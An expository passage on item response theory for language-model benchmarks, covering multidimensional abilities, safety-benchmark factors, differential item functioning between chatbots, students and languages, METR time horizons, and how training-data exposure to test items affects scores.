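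### Why the axes can turn

The formula with two abilities depends on the abilities and discriminations only through the sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. For a language model with abilities (1, 2) and an item with discriminations (1, 0.5), the sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Rotating both pairs 45 degrees clockwise changes the abilities to (2.12, 0.71) and the discriminations to (1.06, −0.35), but the sum is still 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. Applying the same rotation to every model and every item leaves all the sums unchanged, so the angle of the axes is as arbitrary as the scale's zero and unit.

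The analyst chooses the names of the abilities, because "mathematics" and "law" fit the answers exactly as well as "general strength" and "mathematics rather than law". Rotating the axes doesn't change the number of abilities, the predictions, or the angles between items.

Analysts can choose the orientation of the ability axes in several ways. They can require one item to have no discrimination on the second ability, which makes the orientation depend on an arbitrary choice of item. They can rotate the axes until each item depends mainly on one ability, and may let the axes be non-perpendicular if the abilities are correlated. Or they can decide before fitting which items belong to which ability, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench's categories and as analysts do with named skills in cognitive diagnostic models. This removes the freedom to rotate but requires assuming the structure.

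### When stronger models miss what weaker ones solve

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue in *JE-IRT*, using the answers of 112 models on ten benchmarks, that language models cannot be ranked in a single order even within one benchmark. They reason that if such an order existed, a stronger model would solve nearly everything a weaker one solves. On two mathematics benchmarks, the stronger model in many pairs fell far short of this.

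That test is too strict for an item response model, which predicts many such reversals by chance. If two language models with abilities 0 and 1 answer Rasch items of difficulty 0, the stronger one fails 27% of all items. It also fails 27% of the items the weaker one solved, since the two models' answers are independent once ability is fixed. If the stronger model's ability is 2, the figure is still 12%. Yao and colleagues compared their figures with zero instead of with such a baseline.

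Some reversals happen by chance, because a model's result on the same question can change from one run to the next. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to the same hosted models more than once at temperature zero. The typical model changed its result on 2.8% of the items in one benchmark and on 25% of those in TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can change the automatic grade. Other reversals come from lasting quirks, such as a fact that one model happened to learn. These quirks count as a second ability only if they recur across a group of items.

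Yao and colleagues also fitted a 2PL model that allowed negative discriminations and found that many items had values near or below zero. With 112 models, the standard error of a weak discrimination is about 0.2, so an item with a true discrimination of 0.3 has roughly a 6% chance of being estimated as negative. Wrong answer keys also produce negative values, as the experiment with 128 classifiers showed. The near-zero and negative values are therefore good evidence that many items measure the shared ability poorly, but weaker evidence that language models have several abilities.

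Their alternative represents each language model and each question as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A neural network computes the question's arrow from its text. The model's ability on a question is the length of its arrow measured along the question's direction, and the question's difficulty is the length of its own arrow:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability along the question − length of the question)))

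Suppose model A's abilities on two skills are (3, 1) and model B's are (1, 3). A question with weights (1, 0) depends only on the first skill. If its difficulty is 1, A has an 88% chance of answering correctly and B has a 50% chance. B has the advantage on a question with weights (0, 1), which depends only on the second skill.

Vectors of 16 numbers were enough to beat the best rival method, which used 252 numbers per model and predicted 74.1% of answers correctly. Guessing the more common outcome for each benchmark reached 71.1%. The result shows that a question's text helps predict which models will solve it, but leaves open how much a second ability adds, because none of the rival methods fitted a single ability.

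### The general factor and model size

Studies of whole benchmarks usually find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance and had a correlation above 0.76 with every benchmark. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and cited an earlier study of 591 models in which the figure was about 66%. The figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40% to 60%.

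Part of the general factor comes from mixing generations of models. Krakauer's 19 models ranged from Llama 2 to o1-preview, and later models were better at nearly everything. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models split the general factor, but acknowledges that four models can't confirm it. Four models are also too few to establish that a general factor was present, because their scores on four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average.

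Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested whether model size (the number of parameters) could explain the correlations between 4,395 models' scores on 19 subtasks of BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted what size predicts for each subtask, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of 19. Size therefore accounts for a meaningful part of the general factor, but well under half.

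Kearns makes the stronger claim that the factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the explained variance, and size predicted about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When the analysis converted scores to log-odds and treated size as a cause, the largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. The log-odds analysis without size gave almost the same result, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion broke up the dominant factor, not size. The division of variance between factors also depends on how the analyst rotates the axes.

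A general ability could be real even if it were perfectly correlated with model size. Larger models may well be better at most tasks, in which case a single score would summarize their performance and size would be one reason for it. But two benchmarks may appear to measure the same skill only because the sample runs from tiny models to huge ones. Among models of similar size, the correlation could be much weaker.

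### Safety benchmarks

The case for several abilities is strongest when one benchmark rewards behaviour that another penalises. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items. They compared the Rasch model with the 2PL and rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. Only the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favoured the Rasch model on seven of them, which they attribute to the BIC's heavy penalty for the 2PL's hundreds of extra parameters.

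They then estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Three was the smallest number of factors that passed a conventional test of fit. As a check, they fitted all the items together and predicted the complete answers of models left out of the calibration.

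| Abilities | Log loss per answer, left-out models | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 582,104 |
| 2 | 0.394 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 573,025 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 582,976 |

Model fit improves most from one ability to two, and the two-ability model has the best BIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude that there are at least two abilities, and they use three to describe the benchmarks.

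The first factor is called refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlates with them at between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more requests of every kind scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, so averaging the three hides the change. The second factor, truthfulness, comes from TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is unrelated to the first.

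The third factor, called contextual harm, is doubtful. It depends on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and models' estimated abilities on the two correlate at 0.58. But AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests with little context. These two are also the only benchmarks of the eight that the researchers graded by matching strings of text. They graded the others with trained classifiers, language-model judges or a similarity score. The factor may therefore reflect the shared grading method, which could be tested by regrading both benchmarks with a language-model judge.

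*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, fits an item response model to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. The fit used no information about which benchmark was which, but it produced one dimension that matched reasoning and one that matched safety. Repeated fits gave the same two dimensions. The table shows how some benchmarks' scores correlate with each dimension.

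| Benchmark | Content | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | hard exam questions | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | attempts to trick a model into harm | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The refusal benchmarks have negative values in the safety column because the direction of an axis is as arbitrary as its angle, and here a higher number means less safe. Laboratories usually report BBQ as a safety test, but it correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and not detectably with safety. A low BBQ score may mostly reflect a failure to work out who did what in a short story. On WMDP, not knowing dangerous facts counts as a success, so models that reason better score worse.

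BenchMIRT predicted hidden answers correctly 79% of the time, against 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This comparison doesn't show whether the second ability improved the predictions, since a fit with one ability and a separate difficulty for each question would also beat that method. Ai2 found that the plain average ranked models on hidden questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did.

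The number of abilities depends on what the analyst puts in.

| Study | Benchmarks | Models | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 of general capability | 156 | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 subtasks of BBH | 4,395 | 5 |
| Ai2 | 6 reasoning, 10 safety | 100 | 2 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 8 safety | 134 | 2 or 3 |
| Stewart and colleagues | HarmBench alone | 81 | more than 1 |

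A narrower set of questions can yield more abilities than a broad one, partly because averaging over a whole benchmark hides the differences inside it. Sample size also matters. In random tables the largest eigenvalue is about 1.5 with 156 models and ten benchmarks, but about 1.1 with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks, so Kearns could detect much smaller factors. Two counts of abilities are comparable only if the benchmarks, models and counting rules are similar.

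### Two abilities in planning

In the formula at the start of this section, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested a formula in which it can't. They gave 1,040 items from the benchmark ACPBench-Hard to 11 open-weight models under up to three conditions: answering directly, reasoning first, and working with files as a scratchpad. That made about 30 examinees. The formula multiplies two Rasch probabilities:

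P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

When a task has two parts that draw on different abilities, one formula for the chance of success multiplies the chances on each part. A language model with a 95% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second then succeeds 19% of the time. Psychometricians call this formula noncompensatory. Its ability axes can't be rotated freely because rotation changes the product, but the zero point of each ability scale still has to be chosen.

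The first ability, operational reasoning, is working out which actions are possible in a situation and what they would change. The second, structural enumeration, is working out which situations a series of actions could reach. Operational reasoning rose steeply with model size and when models reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. Structural enumeration hardly changed with size and fell when models used the scratchpad.

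The product formula predicted hidden answers better than the one-ability formula did, with a log loss of 0.325 against 0.357. Huang and colleagues also report that a formula with two interchangeable abilities barely improved on the one-ability formula, and conclude that the abilities can't substitute for each other. But their interchangeable version, θ₁ + θ₂ − d, weights the abilities the same way for every item. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ is one number per model, so this version is the one-ability Rasch model with more parameters. They didn't test a version in which items weight the two abilities differently.

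The published BIC values favour two abilities, but they imply a sample of nine examinees, and with ten or more, BIC favours one ability. Also, if structural enumeration is nearly the same for every model, the second factor in the product is nearly a fixed number for each item. The formula then reduces to one ability with a ceiling on each item, much like the upper limit in the 4PL. Items that no tested model can solve reliably would produce the same result.

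An experiment gives better support for the two abilities. When Huang and colleagues gave one model a verified list of all reachable situations, its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. On the existing scales, that run was higher in structural enumeration by 0.22 to 0.80 logits, and operational reasoning didn't detectably change.

### Which models and items attract each other

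Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model, or LSIRM, which needs no names for abilities. It places every model and every item on a flat map and adds the distance between them to the Rasch formula:

log-odds of success = θ + e − distance

If two models have equal ability θ, and an item lies 1 unit from the first and 3 units from the second on the map, the first model's log-odds of solving it are higher by 2. Items that the same models solve unexpectedly often end up close together. The map affects predictions only through distances, so the analyst can rotate or flip it without changing the predictions.

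In a map of 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items, neighbouring items often had the same correct answer. This was measured with an index on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that an item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task always share its answer. Yes-or-no items scored 0.96, so much of the map showed which models lean towards "Yes" and which towards "No", as in Web of Lies. Adding a term for how well each model does on items with each correct answer lowered the index to 0.37.

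Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items, or 37%, exactly one of them was right. That alone doesn't prove that they have different abilities, because two models with identical abilities would disagree just as often if, on every item, both had a 75% chance of being right or both had a 25% chance. The answer terms are stronger evidence. They helped Phi and hurt DeepSeek, and leaving them out of the score moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

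Whether to leave out label effects depends on the purpose of the ranking. In a separate test with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option labels such as "(B)" with a ranking based on the full text of the options. Removing the label effects lowered the rank correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88, so the correction didn't recover that order.

Answer preferences are only part of what a single ability misses. In a sample of 100 models, adding the map reduced the log loss on hidden answers from 0.354 to 0.332, even after the researchers had given each model a separate level for every combination of task and correct answer.

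## Is a difficult item equally difficult for people, for models and across languages?

A calibration estimates an item's difficulty from the answers of one group of examinees. Suppose students find it easy to count the letters in a word (b = −2) and hard to recall the year of a treaty (b = 1), while language models find the counting hard (b = 1) and the recall easy (b = −2). Each set of difficulties is correct for the group it came from. Scoring a student with the models' difficulties could give a badly wrong ability estimate.

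Invariance rules out such reversals. Under the Rasch model, it means that the difficulties from two groups differ by the same amount on every item, and only because the zero of each scale is arbitrary. Plotted against each other, the two sets of difficulties then lie on a line with slope 1, apart from estimation error. An item well off the line has differential item functioning (DIF), meaning it is easier for one group than for equally able members of another. Lalor and colleagues relied on invariance when they calibrated items on online workers and then gave a neural network a percentile among those workers.

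DIF often occurs because an item requires a second ability. If a chemistry item also requires reading a diagram, and models read diagrams worse than students do, the item will be harder for models than for students with the same overall chemistry score.

### Two tests for DIF

Comparing the share of right answers in each group doesn't reveal DIF, because one group may be more able overall. The Mantel-Haenszel test compares the groups within bands of similar ability. Here is an invented item, with bands based on the number of other items each examinee solved.

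| Ability band | Students who solved it | Chatbots that solved it | Students' odds ÷ chatbots' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 0.44 |
| High | 320 of 400 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0.44 |
| Everyone | 360 of 500 (72%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 1.10 |

The chatbots did slightly worse overall, but only because most of them are in the low band. Within each band they did better. The test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

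α = sum of (students right × chatbots wrong ÷ band size) / sum of (students wrong × chatbots right ÷ band size)

For this item, α is 6.10 / 13.71, or 0.44. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of α is approximately the gap between the item's difficulties for the two groups, so the item is about 0.8 logits easier for chatbots. The Educational Testing Service conventionally classifies DIF as large when the odds differ by a factor of 2 or more, and as negligible when the factor is below 1.5.

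The logistic regression test puts both groups into one equation:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the number of other items solved, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. The analyst fits the equation without the G terms, then adds them one at a time and checks whether each improves the fit by more than chance would. If β₂ is nonzero and β₃ is zero, the difference in difficulty between the groups is constant. A nonzero β₃ means that the difference changes with ability, as it does when the item discriminates more sharply in one group. If β₂ = 2 and β₃ = −0.2, chatbots do better than students with the same R when R is below 10 and worse when it is above 10. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss this pattern because opposite advantages in different bands cancel out.

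### Why the tests need anchors

Both tests match examinees on their answers to other items, so they work only if most of those items function the same way in the two groups. Psychometricians use the term "anchors" for items they trust to do this.

Suppose that only the first of five Rasch items is harder for chatbots than for people, by 2 logits. If an analyst sets the average difficulty to zero in each group, the first item will appear 1.6 logits harder for chatbots and each of the others 0.4 logits easier. Using the other four items as anchors gives the correct differences, 2 logits for the first item and zero for the rest. But the analyst has to know which items are equally difficult for both groups before running the test meant to identify them. The usual remedy, called purification, is to test every item, drop those that show differential item functioning (DIF) from the anchors, and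 repeat until the set of anchors stops changing.

No choice of anchors can detect a drift that affects every item equally. If all five items were 1 logit harder for chatbots, the answers would look exactly like those of chatbots 1 logit less able.

### Chatbots and students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied both statistical tests to a 22-item high school chemistry exam taken by 931 students and to the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. The six chatbots were an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each answered both sets of questions 20 times in separate sessions, reading each set in full as a PDF.

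The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 items, and logistic regression flagged 20 of those 46. On all 20, the two tests gave opposite results for which group had the advantage. On chemistry item 6, for example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were right, although the two groups had similar averages over the whole test (71% and 76%). Logistic regression showed a chatbot disadvantage on this item, consistent with the raw scores, but the Mantel-Haenszel test showed a chatbot advantage. The Mantel-Haenszel analysis most likely swapped the two groups, in which case the tests' directions match on all 20 items.

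Zeinfeld and colleagues instead responded to the disagreement by looking for false alarms. In a placebo check, they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen students and reran both tests 50 times for each exam, so any flagged item was a false alarm. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was noisy and logistic regression much more stable.

Zeinfeld and colleagues' counts support this only for the entrance exam, where the Mantel-Haenszel test raised 67 false alarms in 2,000 chances (3.4%) and logistic regression raised none. On the chemistry test, the Mantel-Haenszel test raised 28 in 1,100 chances (2.5%) and logistic regression between 31 and 40. A test at the 5% level should produce some false alarms, and these rates are all below 5%. Most of the logistic regression alarms came from three chemistry items that barely correlated with the rest of the test. The paper therefore recommends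 logistic regression for items whose correlation with the score on the other items is at least 0.2, a sensible filter.

The placebo check does not address a more serious problem. The 60 substitute students were different people, but the 120 chatbot runs came from only six systems, each run 20 times, so they are not 120 independent examinees. If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.5 on an item, the formula for related models gives 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 11 independent examinees. A score of 48% on item 6 could mean that three chatbots nearly always solved it and three nearly always failed. Copying the answers of six students 20 times each would have made a more realistic placebo.

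Two chemistry experts then examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. Chatbots did better than equally able students on four items. One had a wrong option based on the common misconception that table salt consists of atoms, and another required working out which substance gains electrons in a reaction. Chatbots did worse on items with particle diagrams that left out the solvent molecules, and on calculations that required careful reading, such as noticing that a stated volume applied only to gases.

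These descriptions are plausible but weakly supported. The experts knew which group had done better on each item, and they didn't examine any unflagged items for comparison. They also attributed the chatbots' success on one item to keeping track of quantities over several steps, but attributed their failure on another partly to errors that build up over several steps. The newest chatbots may also have done better on some items because they had trained on those questions.

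### Do models find the same items hard as people do?

If the same questions were hard for models and students, test developers could try out new questions on models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, checked this with 18 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 549 questions on reading, history and economics from a national assessment of American schoolchildren and 504 reading questions for learners of English. They recorded the probability each model gave to each question's four options, then adjusted the models' confidence to match the students' answers as closely as possible. Their results are a best case because they used the same questions for the adjustment and the evaluation.

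The correlation between a model's probability for the right option and the share of people who chose it was highest on intermediate-level English questions, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about a third of the variation in difficulty. The correlations were weaker on most other sets and negative on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, where models tended to give the right option a higher probability when fewer children chose it.

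Larger models didn't match the human item difficulties better than smaller ones did. The models' confidence correlated much more closely with one another's than with the students' results, which suggests that a calibration on models describes what is hard for models of that kind. Almost no model predicted which wrong answers attract people better than a baseline that gave every wrong option the same probability.

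### The same question in another language

Comparing languages is cleaner, because the same models can answer an item in each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU exam questions in seven. The researchers fitted an item response model to each language separately and measured how similar the item rankings were using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Unrelated rankings give about 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven.

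| Item parameter | W on mathematics problems | W on MMLU, by subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Item difficulty carries over moderately well from the English version of a test to a translation, and better in science and medicine than in the humanities or business. Discrimination hardly carries over at all. In at least one subject area, the two versions' discrimination estimates agreed no better than chance, so the English estimates are mostly noise when applied to the translation.

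Item difficulty is much more similar between some pairs of languages than others, which an average over all languages does not show. On the mathematics problems, the rank correlation of difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu.

To test individual items for DIF, the researchers aligned each language's scale with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least across languages. They then tested the rest. On average, 48% of the tested mathematics problems and 32% of the tested MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from English, and the typical shifts over all tested items were 1.14 and 1.50 logits. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%. If none of the anchors shifted in difficulty, the 48% and 32% averages correspond to about 36% and 24% of all items. But some anchors may have shifted too,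 because they were chosen using the same answers as the test and an item can keep its rank while its difficulty changes.

The researchers conclude that the instability comes from particular items rather than whole languages, so better translations could fix some of it. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may perform more evenly in the languages where these models were weaker.

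### Can anyone find good anchors?

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, examined the anchor problem directly. They sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 16 models from five companies, ten times each, under up to four sampling settings. That made 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. An "item" is a request, and a safe response counts as success. Their formula extends the 2PL:

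log-odds of a safe response = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is a configuration's general safety, and δ is how much that changes in a given language. The request's difficulty in English is β, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and the extra difficulty of this request in this language is τ, which is the DIF. Adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves the predictions unchanged, so without anchors the data can't separate a hard language from a set of badly translated requests.

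Purification did not produce usable anchors. After the researchers removed requests that nearly every configuration or almost no configuration handled safely, no request behaved alike in all ten languages. When they kept those requests, purification produced anchors, but these covered such a narrow range of difficulty that γ and τ were almost inseparable (a correlation of 0.94).

They therefore ranked the requests with Lord's χ², which divides the squared difference between an item's parameters in two groups by the sampling variance of that difference. For a Rasch item whose two difficulties differ by 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.2, χ² is 0.36 / 0.08, or 4.5, which is significant at the 5% level. The 40 requests with the lowest average χ² across the nine other languages became the anchors. Because even these might drift slightly, the researchers gave their τ a tight prior around zero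 instead of fixing it at zero.

Researchers tested this method on simulated answers, where they knew which requests had drifted. The typical drift was 0.46 logits, and they repeated each condition 300 times. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors had in fact drifted.

| Share of requests that drift | Anchors picked at random | Half drift harder, half easier | All drift harder | Mix estimated from the real data |
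|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 60% | 27% |

The method works well when drifts in opposite directions balance, even if half the requests drift. It fails when half drift the same way, because the answers then look the same whether one half became harder or the other half became easier. The mix of drifts in the last column, 59% harder and 41% easier, is only partly reassuring because it comes from a fit that used the method's own anchors. Zhang and colleagues accept that it is a check of consistency, not independent evidence.

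Other checks on the real data gave mixed results. In a logistic regression test, the anchors showed less DIF than the remaining requests, but the test still flagged the typical anchor in three of the nine languages. The researchers also refitted the formula with each of the other languages as the reference instead of English. Any two lists of the 100 requests with the largest τ shared about 55 entries on average, where chance would give three or four. So nearly half of such a list depends on the choice of reference language, which is arbitrary.

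It is much better established that DIF exists than which items show it, because the list of items depends on where the zero of τ lies and the predictions don't. On held-out answers, including τ raised the probability that the fitted model scored a random safe response above a random unsafe one from 0.89 to 0.94. Some extreme cases have plain causes, such as the mistranslation of "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. In 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers saw a cultural gap, such as a reference to an American institution.

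### Difficulty from the content of the item

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by taking an item's difficulty from a source other than the examinees' answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and volume of work. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with example questions for each. GPT-4o then assigned each of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks a level on every rubric.

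To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate against that level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve reaches 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 on natural sciences. The calculation uses only that model's answers, so, unlike in an ordinary item response fit, adding models to the study would not change its score.

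The scale still refers to a population, but of people instead of models. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 would solve an item at level 3, and each further level divides that share by ten. When few people succeed, each level adds about 2.3 logits of difficulty. These shares come from GPT-4o's reading of the rubrics, not from measurement, so a different annotator could shift the scale. GPT-4o's levels agreed well with the consensus of five human annotators (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good), but those annotators were on the research team.

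To test whether such levels predict success, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models, using each item's levels and how easily it could be guessed. Given one item that the model solved and one that it failed, the classifiers gave the solved one the higher chance of success 84% of the time on average. On benchmarks not seen in training, the figure was 75%. So the levels capture much of what makes items hard for models, though less on unfamiliar material. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches GPT-4o's score on the pairwise comparison above (0.88) and shouldn't be read as the share of correct forecasts.

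### Difficulty from human working time

METR's time horizon takes difficulty from people directly, by timing them. The measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, is in effect an item response curve with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which P is 0.5) and β is the slope. The result is easy to interpret, and a task's difficulty doesn't change when new models are added. In METR's latest capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this ability is becoming harder to measure.

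The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by comparing human time with each task's difficulty for AI, estimated from the systems' own results. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Horizon estimates that accounted for this flat stretch also predicted results better. It matters little when comparing two models whose horizons are both well beyond 30 minutes.

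Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), METR averages the times of successful attempts, ignores failed ones, and substitutes an estimate where no one succeeded. Counting the failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

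The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor without changing their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the true horizons of the best models have grown faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this. Testing it will probably get harder as tasks get longer, because each human attempt will take more time.

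## What happens when an examinee may have trained on the items?

Training on a task's solution may greatly raise a language model's chance of success, but it does not change how long the task takes people. Testing organisations call this problem item preknowledge and treat it as cheating. A language model can have preknowledge without any attempt to cheat, because developers train it on vast amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. A model has been exposed to an item if its training data contained the item, its answer or a close copy.

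### Kinds of exposure

Suppose a benchmark contains the problem "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve pens cost?" Training data could help a model with it in several ways.

| What the training data contained | Example | What else it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | The same words, with the answer £8 | Nothing |
| A paraphrase | "Three pens are £2. What is the price of a dozen?" | Nothing |
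| A near-equivalent item | "Apples cost £4 for five. How much do twenty cost?" | Problems of the same form |
| The format | Thousands of other school word problems with worked answers | The rest of the benchmark |
| The subject | A textbook chapter on proportion | Arithmetic in general |

A model can also store an answer without using it. Braun (2026) recounts in *Excess Separability* that Magar and Schwartz called storing an answer memorisation and using it exploitation. Magar and Schwartz found that how much memorised items raise a score depends on how developers fine-tune the model. A model that can recite a question therefore may not owe its score to memorisation.

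Students learn mathematics by working through old exam papers, and nobody objects if a model has read the capital of Mongolia before a geography test. Whether a gain from training counts as ability depends on whether it extends as far as the skill the score is meant to measure. If the score is meant to measure arithmetic in general, a gain limited to problems like those in the benchmark is exposure. A company whose work looks just like the benchmark could reasonably count the same gain as ability.

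Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, on copies of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. How far the gains extended varied between experiments. The benchmarks included MuSR, which consists of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and MBPP, which consists of short programming problems.

| Training material | Score before | Half with copies in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
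|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66% | 88% | 87% | 28%, 28% |
| MuSR, rewritten copies | 66% | 86% | 86% | 28%, 29% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46% | 63% | 49% | 55%, 49% |
| MBPP, rewritten copies | 46% | 55% | 54% | 55%, 67% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the unseen half as on the half it had trained on, but it did not improve on other detective puzzles. Part of the gain may be real skill, because the training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model. A related benchmark, with scores of 28%, may also have been too hard to show a modest improvement. On MBPP, training on exact copies of items improved performance almost only on those items.

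Near-copies are common in practice. The same researchers searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its earlier training data, and used an AI judge to decide which matches were equivalent. Every MBPP problem had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the problems from the programming site Codeforces. The fine-tuning data also contained exact copies of 70% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, although the developers had tried to remove test items.

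### Where the boost goes

Exposure adds a boost d to the log-odds of success in the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = θᵢ − bⱼ + dᵢⱼ

The boost for model i on item j can be any mixture of three parts. Let uᵢ be the model's average boost over all items, vⱼ the amount by which an item's average boost exceeds the overall average, and rᵢⱼ whatever is left. Then

log-odds of success = (θᵢ + uᵢ) − (bⱼ − vⱼ) + rᵢⱼ

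The first bracket contains one number per model and the second contains one number per item, so together they have the form of a Rasch model without exposure. The estimated ability absorbs u and the estimated difficulty absorbs v. Only r can be detected from the response table.

In this invented example, model A has trained on items 1 and 2, model B on item 1 and model C on none, and each exposure adds 3 logits. Each cell shows the true boost, followed by the remainder r.

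| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Model part u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, remainder 0 | 3, remainder 1 | 0, remainder −1 | 2 |
| Model B | 3, remainder 1 | 0, remainder −1 | 0, remainder 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 0, remainder −1 | 0, remainder 0 | 0, remainder 1 | 0 |
| Item part v | 1 | 0 | −1 | |

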